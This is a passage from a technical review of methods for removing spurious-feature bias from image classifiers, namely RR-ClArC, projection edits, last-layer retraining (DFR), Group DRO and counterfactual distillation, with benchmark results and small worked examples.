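In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $D$ is 50,176. A grey square of 16 pixels with the same total effect as brightness would incur a penalty about 3,000 times as large. The penalty therefore does little to stop the classifier from using brightness, and it penalizes any valid feature that depends on a few pixels far more heavily.

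Rieger and colleagues found the same contrast with digits. RRR reached 99.0% accuracy on a version with grey squares in the corners. On another version, where each digit had its own colour in training and the test inverted the colours, RRR scored 0.2%, the same as the uncorrected network. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits each class score into a part that comes from chosen pixels and a remainder, and penalises the first part without using gradients. It reached 31.0% on the coloured digits, where guessing would give 10%.

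RRR also did badly on the skin-lesion images, although the patches have a clear location. The AUC on images without patches fell from 0.87 to 0.75. This comparison is less reliable because, with limited memory, Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and could not search widely for good settings.

### The RR-ClArC loss

RR-ClArC, short for "right reason class artifact compensation", is the method that Dreyer and colleagues propose. It moves the penalty from the pixels to a hidden layer and replaces the masks with a concept direction $v$, so the developer only has to label which images contain the feature. The loss for one image is

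$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a[\,m \cdot h(a)\,] \cdot v\big)^2$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy.
- $a$ is the image's activation and $h(a)$ the list of class scores, as before.
- $m$ is a list of weights, one for each class, so $m \cdot h(a)$ is a weighted sum of the scores.
- $\nabla_a$ is the gradient with respect to the activation. Its product with $v$ is the slope of the weighted sum along the concept direction.
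- $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

If $m$ is 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest, the slope is the sensitivity $S(x)$ used in the TCAV score. Squaring the slope penalizes positive and negative values equally, so learning an equally strong opposite bias would not reduce the penalty.

The correction has four steps:

1. Compute $v$ at the chosen layer, which is the last convolutional layer in the experiments of Dreyer and colleagues.
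2. Freeze all the weights up to and including that layer.
3. For each batch of training images, compute the class scores and the cross-entropy, then the slope of the weighted sum along $v$.
4. Adjust the weights of the head to lower the total loss. Dreyer and colleagues repeated this for ten passes through the training images.

Freezing the extractor keeps $v$ valid. If the earlier layers could change, they could encode the band-aid along another direction, and the slope along the old $v$ would then fall to zero while the head still received information about the band-aid. But a frozen extractor cannot learn new features. The head can only make better use of features already in the activation, so the claim that other features can develop applies less fully here than in the tests by Ross and colleagues. Dreyer and colleagues note that a developer could unfreeze the layers afterwards and train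 on clean data, if any exist.

Fine-tuning can be compared exactly with editing when the head is linear. If the score of a class is $w \cdot a + b$, its gradient is $w$ at every $a$. With $m$ set to 1 for that class alone, the penalty is then $\lambda(w \cdot v)^2$. A very large $\lambda$ forces $w \cdot v$ to zero, as a projection edit does, but fine-tuning also refits the rest of $w$ to the data, while the edit leaves it unchanged.

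Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ as before and $w = (2, 1)$, so that $w \cdot v = 2$. The edit changes the weights to $w - 2v = (0.8, -0.6)$. Fine-tuning could instead produce $(4, -3)$, which also has no component along $v$ but responds five times as strongly to the remaining direction. In two dimensions, only one direction remains, so fine-tuning can change only the size and sign of the weight along it. In a layer with 512 numbers, 511 independent directions remain, and training can set the weight along each one separately.

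*Concept Distillation* (2023) describes a related penalty, also for fine-tuning a trained network over a few passes. It penalises the absolute cosine of the angle between the concept direction and the gradient of the training loss, rather than the gradient of the class scores.

RR-ClArC was still a serious candidate in 2026. Delzer and Bender chose it for their comparison because they considered it a plausible rival to the most popular corrections and knew of no standard benchmark that included it.

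### Correcting a single class

A feature can be spurious for one class and valid for another. P-ClArC resets the activation for all classes, but RR-ClArC can restrict its penalty to one class through $m$.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They added a camera-style timestamp to half the training images of "tench", a fish. To make the networks depend on it more, they also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them as tench, as in a backdoor attack. Printed digits are useful evidence for some other classes. For each network, Dreyer and colleagues selected the 20 classes whose scores rose most when a timestamp appeared. The list for VGG-16 includes "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "web site", but also "bathing cap" and "nematode".

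Dreyer and colleagues then measured accuracy on images without an added timestamp. P-ClArC and A-ClArC both significantly lowered VGG-16's accuracy on the selected classes. A-ClArC, the fine-tuning method that Anders and colleagues tested alongside their edit, gives every activation the artifact's typical value along $v$ during training. RR-ClArC and RRR preserved accuracy on these classes when their penalties applied only to "tench". When applied to all classes, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy about as much as the other two ClArC methods, so the benefit came from using $m$ to restrict the penalty to one class.

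The effect of P-ClArC varied between networks. In ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on the selected classes. Dreyer and colleagues explain that resetting an activation to the anchor value can strengthen the timestamp direction in images where it was weaker than average, which helps classes that rely on digits.

The test images had no added timestamp, so the test shows that the correction spared other classes but does not measure how completely it removed the timestamp's influence on "tench". In theory, a timestamp could still favour "tench" by lowering the other 999 scores, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score and the penalty applies only to "tench".

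### What the penalty costs and how strong to make it

Dreyer and colleagues report that RR-ClArC increased the training time of VGG-16 by about 20%, while RRR increased it by about 73%. RRR has to compute gradients back to the pixels and then differentiate them again to update the weights. RR-ClArC does this only for the head.

These figures are averages over four datasets. RR-ClArC increased training time by between 2% and 10% on three of them and by 67% on the fourth, photographs of celebrities. Even there, one pass took 66 seconds instead of 40, so ten passes took about eleven minutes. The gap between the methods was much larger for EfficientNet-B0, where RRR increased training time by about 750% on average.

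Finding a good $\lambda$ can take more compute than the penalty itself. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values between 50 and $10^{12}$. The best value for the X-rays was $10^8$ with VGG-16 and $5 \times 10^{11}$ with EfficientNet-B0, so a value that suits one network may be useless for another.

As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy on biased images rose to a peak and then fell. The heatmaps for VGG-16 showed the least use of the spurious feature near that peak. Beyond it, the heatmaps for the X-rays and skin lesions no longer made sense. Dreyer and colleagues expect this when $v$ is slightly wrong or overlaps with a valid feature, because a strong penalty then suppresses useful information too. Strong penalties took full effect after one pass, while weak ones needed more. With very strong penalties, accuracy fell further with every pass.

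Finding the turning point requires images in which the spurious feature does not match the class, and an ordinary validation set has few or none. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger $\lambda_1$ made the cross-entropy negligible by comparison and reduced the network to guessing.

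Delzer and Bender chose $\lambda$, $m$, the form of the penalty, the layer and the type of concept direction by average group accuracy on validation sets, most of which had only two images in each minority group. They conclude that such choices are unreliable with so few images. One sign of this is that some corrections did better with error-prone automatic group labels than with the true ones. P-ClArC also requires a layer and a direction, but it has no $\lambda$ or $m$.

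### How the penalty can fall without unlearning

A small slope along $v$ does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the feature. The possibilities below follow from the formula. Dreyer and colleagues did not design experiments to separate them, but some results from their comparison of several versions of the penalty are relevant.

The simplest way for training to lower the penalty is to shrink all the scores. If it multiplies every class score by 0.1, the highest score stays the highest, so the answers don't change, but the squared slope falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Cross-entropy discourages this because it rises when smaller scores make the network less confident in right answers. With a large $\lambda$, however, the drop in the penalty can outweigh the rise in cross-entropy.

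A cosine penalty prevents this, because the angle between the gradient and $v$ does not depend on the size of the scores. But the cosine also falls if the gradient grows in other directions while the slope along $v$ stays the same, which helps only if those directions represent valid features rather than noise.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the squared slope, the absolute slope and the cosine on VGG-16, and none was clearly better than the others. Shrinking the scores is therefore unlikely to explain much of RR-ClArC's effect. Accuracy on biased images also rose in all their experiments, and scaling all the scores by the same factor cannot raise accuracy.

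Slopes can also cancel between classes. Suppose a band-aid raises the "benign" score with a slope of 3 and lowers the "malignant" score with a slope of −3. If $m = (1, 1)$, the slopes add up to zero and so does the penalty, although the band-aid strongly affects the answer. Dreyer and colleagues address this by drawing each entry of $m$ at random from 1 and −1 for every image. Half the time the two signs differ and the squared sum is 36, and the rest of the time it is zero. In general, if $s_k$ is the slope for class $k$, the average penalty is

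$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k m_k s_k\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_k s_k^2$$

because the products of different slopes average out to zero. In the example, this gives $9 + 9 = 18$. The average is zero only if every slope is zero. In practice, random signs worked slightly better than setting all entries to 1, so cancellation seems to have been a minor problem in the network they tested.

Neither random signs nor the cosine helps if the scores are flat at the training images but change between them. A band-aid is either present or absent, so activations may form two clusters along $v$, say around 5 without a band-aid and 11 with one. A head's "benign" score could be constant and low around 5, constant and high around 11, and rise steeply in between. The slope would be zero at every training image, yet adding a band-aid would still change the answer. This is possible because a gradient describes the network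 only to a first approximation, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge.

This can't happen with a linear head because its slope is the same everywhere. For a deeper head, one could also measure the slope at points between the clusters. P-ClArC avoids the problem by moving every activation to the same value along $v$.

Finally, the activation may encode the spurious feature in a second direction. A band-aid has a colour, an edge and a texture, and $v$ may capture only some of these. The penalty restricts only $v$, while the task loss still rewards any other sign of the band-aid, so fine-tuning can increase the head's reliance on the second direction. An edit can also miss this direction, but it cannot increase the head's reliance on it because it involves no training. Cosine penalties and random signs do not help here either.

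One result fits this explanation. In the celebrity photographs, shirt collars are rare on people with blond hair, and EfficientNet-B0 had learned to use them when predicting hair colour. RR-ClArC reduced the average size of the slope along the collar direction from 1.47 to 0.00, in Dreyer and colleagues' units. But the share of the heatmap that fell on the collar dropped only from 26.1% to 21.3%, a change within the margin of error. The same correction reduced the collar's share much more in VGG-16, from 13.6% to 2.3%.

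This does not prove that EfficientNet-B0 used a second direction. The correction clearly had an effect, because the network's accuracy on photographs with collars rose by 19 points. Heatmaps are also an imperfect measure of what a network uses. The developer could penalise several directions at once, but each added direction increases the risk of suppressing valid information.

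## The case for rebalancing the data: last-layer retraining and counterfactual images

Edits and bias-aware losses both act on a named spurious feature, while a third approach changes the mix of training images. Its proponents argue that a biased network usually extracts the valid features already but gives them too little weight, because the spurious feature predicted the correct label in nearly all its training images. If band-aids appeared equally often beside moles and melanomas, a band-aid would no longer help to tell them apart. Ordinary training would then reduce its weight without a concept direction or a penalty.

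### Refitting only the last layer

The standard method is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It has four steps:

1. Set some images aside and train the network on the rest in the usual way, bias included.
2. Label the held-out images by group. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
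3. Pass these balanced images through the trained network and record their activations just before the last layer.
4. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the recorded activations, leaving all earlier layers frozen.

The new layer is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that a single computer can fit in minutes. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it on ten random draws and averaged the weights. Because the balanced set is small compared with the number of activations, they added a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

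*NeuronTune* (2025) gives a formula that shows why the balance matters. It applies to a simple linear model whose input has a valid part and a spurious part. Let $p$ be the share of retraining images in which the spurious feature agrees with the class. The best weights for the spurious part are then

$$u_{\text{spu}} = (2p-1)\,\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\;\gamma$$

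Here $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ measure the noise in the valid and the spurious feature, and $\gamma$ is a fixed vector that describes the spurious feature. If the two features are equally noisy and $p$ is 0.95, the weights are $0.45\,\gamma$. At $p = 0.5$ the weights are zero, no matter how little noise the spurious feature has. The last layer of a real network is also linear, but its inputs may not separate as cleanly into valid and spurious parts.

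### The original evidence

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested whether biased networks learn valid features. They took ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had a matching background. On test images with mixed backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

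This result supports editing as much as retraining, because the head was the same in both tests and its old weights classified the birds well once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class score for a whole image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In such a network, an edit that removed only the background's contribution should be nearly enough to remove the bias.

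Much of the network's ability to recognize birds came from pretraining on ImageNet. An extractor that had never trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% with a new last layer, compared with 53.9% for one trained on Waterbirds from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the small training set of 4,795 images. Pretraining mattered much less on the celebrity photographs, where DFR reached 88.3% with it and 85.0% without it.

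A second experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image in the Dominoes datasets has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which is the spurious feature, and an example from one of two classes that are harder to tell apart in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then used balanced images to fit a logistic regression that predicted the class of the bottom half from the last hidden layer. The regression was highly accurate at telling 7s from 9s and coats from dresses, but much less accurate at telling cars from trucks.

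The same paper includes a control that weakens part of this result. Networks trained only to tell 0 from 1 didn't need to learn the lower half, but with a new last layer they reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The networks trained on the biased images did clearly better only on the 7s and 9s, at about 99%. So for clothing and vehicles, these results don't show that the biased networks had learned the valid feature during biased training. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of training images, the biased networks beat the control on all three datasets.

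In a task with coloured digits, the features get worse as the correlation between colour and class strengthens. Each of the five classes is a pair of digits with its own colour in most of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Share of images with the class's colour | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
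| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on digits with unrelated colours reached 94.5% accuracy. Refitting only the last layer recovered nearly all of that accuracy when colour and digit had a correlation of 95%, but left a gap of 14 points when the correlation was 99.5%.

On the standard benchmarks, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity photographs. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell by about four points on both. Retraining more layers on the same balanced images did not help. On Waterbirds, refitting the last two layers gave the same result as refitting one, and training all layers from scratch gave 35.6%, because the balanced set is too small to train a whole network.

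Last-layer retraining did less well in the paper's test of texture bias. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape. When the two conflict, ResNet-50 follows the shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues concede that full retraining is still better when the goal is the strongest possible preference for shape.

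### Later tests of the claim

The strongest support since then comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had found that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training images, which suggested that the two-stage procedure itself had some benefit. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the number of images fixed.

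Refitting the last layer improved on ordinary training only when the held-out images were better balanced than the training images. The refitted networks also had about the same worst-group accuracy as networks trained entirely at the refitting ratio, so training the extractor on poorly balanced images made little difference once the last layer was refitted on well-balanced ones. This is the result expected under the rebalancing view, although all the networks in the study were pretrained and even the most imbalanced training set had one counterexample for every 20 majority images.

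Results on skin lesions were mixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to ISIC images. The archive has no malignant lesions with a patch, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for refitting and 479 for testing.

| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
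| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The refitted network found many more cancers but raised many more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. Le and colleagues also examined individual units in the last hidden layer and found that DFR had switched off units that responded only to patches. But it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing such a unit's last-layer weight cannot remove its response to patches without also removing its response to lesions.

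The last row of the table shows that, after refitting, the network was better at recognising cancer in images with a patch than in images without one. In the refitting images, all the patches on malignant lesions were pasted in, while those on benign lesions were real. The new layer may have learned that signs of pasting mean cancer. Le and colleagues did not test this, but it is a risk whenever developers balance a dataset with artificial images.

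The network's design probably explains the units that respond to both features. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, point to global average pooling, a step just before the last layer of many convolutional networks. Before pooling, each unit has a value for each position in the image. Pooling replaces these values with their average. If a unit responds to a digit in the top half of a Dominoes image and to a truck in the bottom half, the last layer receives one number for both.

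To measure the effect, Chew and Wang swapped one half of the image for the same half of another image, recorded how much the network's output changed, and computed the valid half's share of the total change. That share was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation. They also replaced the average with a small attention module that learns how much each position should count. Training this module together with the last layer on balanced images, with the rest of the extractor frozen, brought the share to 95.2%.

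They also compared the methods on six datasets, using a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained from random weights. The table gives accuracy on minority images, in which the spurious feature does not match the class.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | DFR with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Celebrity photographs | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
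| Spawrious (generated photographs) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| SpuCo-Animals (four animal classes) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| UrbanCars (several spurious features) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DFR alone achieved more than half of the improvement on every dataset, although Chew and Wang present their results as a failure of last-layer retraining. The results also support a weaker form of the original claim, that the frozen layers contained the valid features, though not always in a form that the last layer could separate. The attention module needs the two features to occupy different parts of the image, and on coloured digits it did no better than DFR.

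Some information may also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The least favourable evidence comes from *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026). In its hardest test, the background colour matched the digit in 99.9% of the training images, and the trained network scored 10% on unbiased images, the same as guessing. The paper's method, BISE, looks for a subnetwork that avoids the bias by switching off some weights and leaving the rest unchanged. The best subnetwork scored 15.7%. A rival method that used unbiased images to guide the search also failed, but fine-tuning the remaining weights improved accuracy considerably.

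The network may still have learned something about the shapes of digits. DFR reached 77.3% on its coloured digits even at a correlation of 100%, though with five classes and a different network. Unlike a subnetwork, which has to use the old weights, DFR can choose new ones. Together, the two results suggest that, under a very strong correlation, switching off parts of a network can fail where training new weights succeeds.

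### Why memorised images teach so little

DFR needs enough images from the smallest group, since that group sets the size of all the others. The 800 training images of Squares include only 16 exceptions, so a balanced subset can hold at most 32 images. The network has also memorised those exceptions.

For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the last layer's weights is

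$$\nabla_w L = (\hat y - y)\,a$$

where $a$ is the activation, $y$ is 1 or 0 for the right class, and $\hat y$ is the probability that the network gives to class 1. Suppose $y$ is 1. For a new image that the bias leads the network to misjudge, $\hat y$ might be 0.1, and the gradient is $-0.9\,a$. For a memorised image, $\hat y$ might be 0.999, and the gradient is $-0.001\,a$, which is 900 times weaker. Balancing the groups does not help if every image in them already has the right answer.

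DFR discards the old last layer, so the loss is large again when retraining starts. But the extractor may have memorised the exceptions through accidental details, such as a speck of noise. The new layer can then use those details, which new images will lack, to classify the balanced set. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend reserving the balanced images before the first training run. A developer who receives a finished network along with the images that trained it can't do this.

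When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training images instead of held-out ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on the celebrity photographs. Both lower figures are still far above those of ordinary training. A small network without pretraining and with a handful of counterexamples is likely to lose more accuracy.

### Group DRO

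Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) rebalances the loss instead of the images. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a group with 1% of the images contributes very little. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the group losses and raises the weight of any group whose loss has been high. If the network relies on band-aids, the loss on malignant images with a band-aid is high, and that group soon dominates the sum.

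This method also fails when the network memorises the training images. A large network can fit every image, so the loss approaches zero in all groups at once and the algorithm has no group left to favour. Sagawa and Hashimoto found that Group DRO failed for this reason until they added strong regularisation, either by penalising large weights more heavily than usual or by stopping training before the network could memorise the minority images. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on a language task and two image tasks.

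Group DRO needs a group label for every training image and some images in each group. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set, yet it did about as well in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. DFR scored 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on the celebrity photographs, while Group DRO scored 91.4% and 88.9%. In Chew and Wang's tests without pretraining, Group DRO beat DFR on four of the six datasets, though only negligibly on one of them. This fits the idea that training the whole network matters more when the extractor is weak.

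Developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already biased, to compare it with the other corrections. This is a harder test, because such a network may have memorised its minority images before Group DRO begins.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

If a group is empty, there is nothing to reweight. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a method from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), creates the missing images. It uses counterfactuals, which are copies of an image with a small change that flips the network's answer. The procedure is as follows:

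1. For each training image, a generator changes the picture until the network switches to another class.
2. A teacher looks at the original and the altered image and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the flip is false, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The developer fine-tunes the network on the enlarged set, or trains a new one, and repeats the process.

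If the network relies on patches, the generator can change its prediction for a patch-free photograph of a melanoma to "benign" by painting a patch beside the lesion. A dermatologist sees that the lesion is still a melanoma, so the new image goes into the training set as malignant with a patch, a group that the ISIC archive lacks.

The published versions differ in what they do with true flips, where the generator changed the lesion itself. The 2023 paper and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) add these images with their new label. Delzer and Bender discard them because the images usually fall into groups that are already large.

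The generator is the difficult part, because it can flip a network's answer by adding faint noise that no person would notice, and the teacher would learn nothing from such an image. Delzer and Bender use a generator called SCE, which makes its changes through a diffusion model, a network trained to produce realistic images. SCE also uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide its changes, which makes it less likely to flip the answer with noise alone. It is designed to change one feature at a time, and it avoids features that it changed in earlier counterfactuals of the same image.

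CFKD requires no group labels and can work even when every training image fits the spurious pattern. Nobody has to name the bias in advance, since the false flips reveal it. But CFKD needs a generator that can produce the relevant change and a teacher who can judge a large number of images. The work grows quickly with the number of classes, because each counterfactual covers only one switch from one class to another.

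CFKD chooses among versions of the network using feedback accuracy, the share of flips that the teacher judges to be true. As the network learns to rely on valid features, more of its flips should involve a real change of class. Feedback accuracy doesn't require a balanced validation set, but it depends on the generator. If the generator cannot draw band-aids, it will produce no false flips with band-aids, and the network will look better than it is.

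In many experiments, an unbiased network replaces the human expert as the teacher. This makes large tests possible, but it also gives CFKD a source of correct answers that a projection edit doesn't have. Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective of the five corrections they compared, though Bender helped develop it.

### What an edit lacks on this view

If the rebalancing view is right, a frozen extractor is not a major obstacle. DFR leaves the extractor unchanged, as a projection edit does, and its results show how much a new last layer can achieve with old features. On this view, the weakness of a projection edit is that it doesn't retrain the head to use the remaining features. The head keeps the weights it learned when the network relied mostly on the spurious feature. DFR retrains all of those weights on images that penalise relying on that feature.

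Balanced images also avoid a problem with the penalty along $v$, which can miss part of the band-aid signal that lies in other directions. In balanced images, the band-aid doesn't predict the class, whichever direction encodes it, so the developer doesn't need to find $v$.

However, rebalancing requires counterexamples. A developer can compute a concept direction from moles with and without band-aids, even if the archive contains no melanoma with a band-aid. DFR and Group DRO need images of such melanomas, and CFKD has to generate them. The three methods are therefore hardest to use when the data are most biased, which is also when the evidence that the network has learned the valid features is weakest.

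## Why removing a direction does not teach a new prediction strategy

A projection edit and last-layer retraining both leave the feature extractor unchanged, and both can stop a network from using a band-aid to make predictions. The edit keeps the weights on all other features, while retraining replaces them. A small invented example shows how much this difference matters and when it has no effect.

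### An example with three numbers

The numbers in this illustration are chosen for easy arithmetic. A classifier has to tell apart two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Its extractor produces three numbers for each image:

- $c$ is the valid feature. It equals $y$ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.
- $s$ is the spurious feature. It equals $y$ in 98% of the training images and $-y$ in the rest.
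- $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and has nothing to do with the class.

The head computes a score and predicts class 1 if the score is positive:

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,c + 2\,s + 0.2\,n$$

The score averages 2.2 on the correct side of zero when $s$ agrees with the class, and 1.8 on the wrong side when it disagrees. The noise in $c$ and $n$ together has a standard deviation of only 0.28, so the classifier is nearly always right in the first case and nearly always wrong in the second. Its accuracy is therefore 98% on an ordinary test set. On a biased test set, where $s = 1$ for every image, it assigns every image to class 1 and its accuracy is 50%.

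Suppose a developer applies a projection edit that fixes $s$ at 0. The score becomes $0.2c + 0.2n$, which gives the right answer for 76% of images on any test set. Accuracy on the biased set rises by 26 percentage points, but the weight on $c$ is still 0.2. The network already used this valid feature a little, and the edit removed the much larger term that outweighed it.

If the developer also refits the head, the head will rely on $c$ alone and reach 84%, the best possible result without $s$. The extra eight points come from dropping $n$, which the old head weighted as heavily as $c$. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' rescaling, which multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor, would not help here because it never changes the sign of the score.

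| Correction | Ordinary test set | Biased test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 50% |
| $s$ fixed at 0 | 76% | 76% |
| $s$ fixed at 0, head refitted | 84% | 84% |
| $s$ fixed at 0, but the old weight on $c$ was 0 | 50% | 50% |
| $s$ fixed at 0, head refitted, but the extractor encodes only $c = 0.3y + \text{noise}$ | 62% | 62% |
| $s$ fixed at $-1$ | 50% | 50% |

If the old head gave $c$ no weight, the edited network performs at chance, even though a new head on the same extractor could reach 84% accuracy. If the extractor encodes the valid feature only weakly, even the best head can't exceed 62%, and the developer has to train earlier layers to do better.

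### A better threshold or a better classifier

In the example, the gain on the biased test set comes entirely from shifting the threshold. Every image in that set has $s = 1$, so the edit subtracts 2 from every score and leaves their order unchanged. The developer could have gotten the same answers by keeping the original network and predicting class 1 only for scores above 2.

AUC shows this because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. On the biased set, it is 0.84 both before and after the edit, and 0.92 after refitting. Accuracy on biased images alone doesn't show whether the threshold improved or the classifier learned a better way to classify.

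The edit helps more on a test set where $s$ varies independently of the class. No single threshold can correct the original network there, because images with $s = 1$ need a different threshold from images with $s = -1$. The edit removes this source of error and raises the AUC from 0.67 to 0.84, but it doesn't improve how the network weighs $c$ against $n$.

The edit can also be as good as retraining. In the example, $c$ and $s$ are independent within each class. With unlimited training images, the head with the lowest cross-entropy would then have the score $2c + 3.9s$. This head is biased too, and gets only 59% accuracy on the biased test set. Fixing $s$ at 0 leaves $2c$, the same score that refitting would produce, and raises accuracy to 84% without any training.

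A biased network may already have the right weights on its valid features. Whether an edit is enough depends on how well the network learned to use those features during training, while the spurious one was also available.

### Choosing the anchor value

The edit in the last row of the table removes all dependence on $s$ and still fails. It fixes $s$ at $-1$, which lowers every score by 2 relative to the successful edit, so the classifier assigns every image to class $-1$. The anchor value matters because the classifier multiplies it by the old weight on $s$ and adds the result to every score.

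Small errors are enough to cause harm:

| Anchor value | Accuracy on class 1 | Accuracy on class −1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 14% | 57% |
| −1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An anchor of 0.25 adds 0.5 to every score, while the valid feature contributes only 0.2 on average. A stronger bias makes this worse because it increases the weight on $s$.

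P-ClArC's anchor is the average value along the concept direction for images of the affected class without the artifact. This choice makes sense when an artifact occurs in only one class, because clean images of both classes then have about the same value. The example has no such neutral state, because if $s = 1$ counts as the artifact, the images of class 1 without it have $s = -1$. P-ClArC's rule would therefore give the worst anchor in the table.

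Anders and colleagues noticed a milder form of the problem in a two-dimensional example where an artifact occurs in one class. After the edit, the boundary between the classes lay too close to the affected class. They accepted this to keep the scores of clean images unchanged, and suggested averaging all images of the affected class as an alternative. In the present example, that average gives an anchor of 0.96, and the edited classifier assigns every image to class 1. Averaging over both classes would work, because the two values of $s$ are equally common overall.

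Delzer and Bender make the same point more generally when they write that whether P-ClArC needs fine-tuning depends on the shape of the learned boundary, and therefore on how the spurious feature is distributed among the classes. If only the threshold is wrong, a developer can correct it with a few labelled images, because the threshold in a two-class problem is a single number. That correction would bring the failed edit back to 76%, but no higher.

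### Which weights are free to change

In the example, P-ClArC changes the weights from $(0.2,\ 2,\ 0.2)$ to $(0.2,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. A very strong RR-ClArC penalty also brings the middle weight to zero, but the outer weights can change too. If a developer fine-tunes the head after a projection edit, the outer weights can also change, so this difference between the methods disappears.

The bias penalty does not change those weights directly. If $w_s$ is the weight on $s$ and $w_c$ the weight on $c$, a penalty on the slope along $s$ is $\lambda w_s^2$, and

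$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_c}\,\lambda w_s^2 = 0$$

The penalty therefore gives no information about whether $c$ is useful. It only keeps the network from using $s$, which raises the cross-entropy. Any change in $w_c$ has to come from training on the cross-entropy.

A deeper head, however, can use a valid feature strongly when a band-aid is absent and hardly at all when it is present. Resetting the band-aid direction to "absent" can then make the head use the valid feature strongly for every image, which can improve the ranking of biased images without any training. This is the best case for editing, and it fits the argument that the network has already learned what it needs from moles without band-aids. But the edit only selects a strategy that the network had already learned.

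### Gradient starvation

The size of the cross-entropy gradient explains why a biased network may have learned so little about its valid features. Let $m$ be the margin, the score multiplied by $y$, so that a positive margin means a right answer. For one image, training pushes the weight on $c$ by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\;y\,c$$

The fraction shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. For most training images in the example, the average margin is 2.2, which gives a fraction of 0.10. The edit lowers the average margin to 0.2, which raises the fraction to 0.45. The same images then push the valid feature more than four times as strongly.

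Training would also reduce the weight on $n$. Images in which the noise points towards the wrong class have smaller margins, so they count for more in the gradient and push that weight towards zero.

The signal weakens the longer the network relies on $s$. If the weight on $s$ grew from 2 to 5, the factor would fall to about 0.005. The 2% of images that contradict $s$ produce large gradients until the network memorises them.

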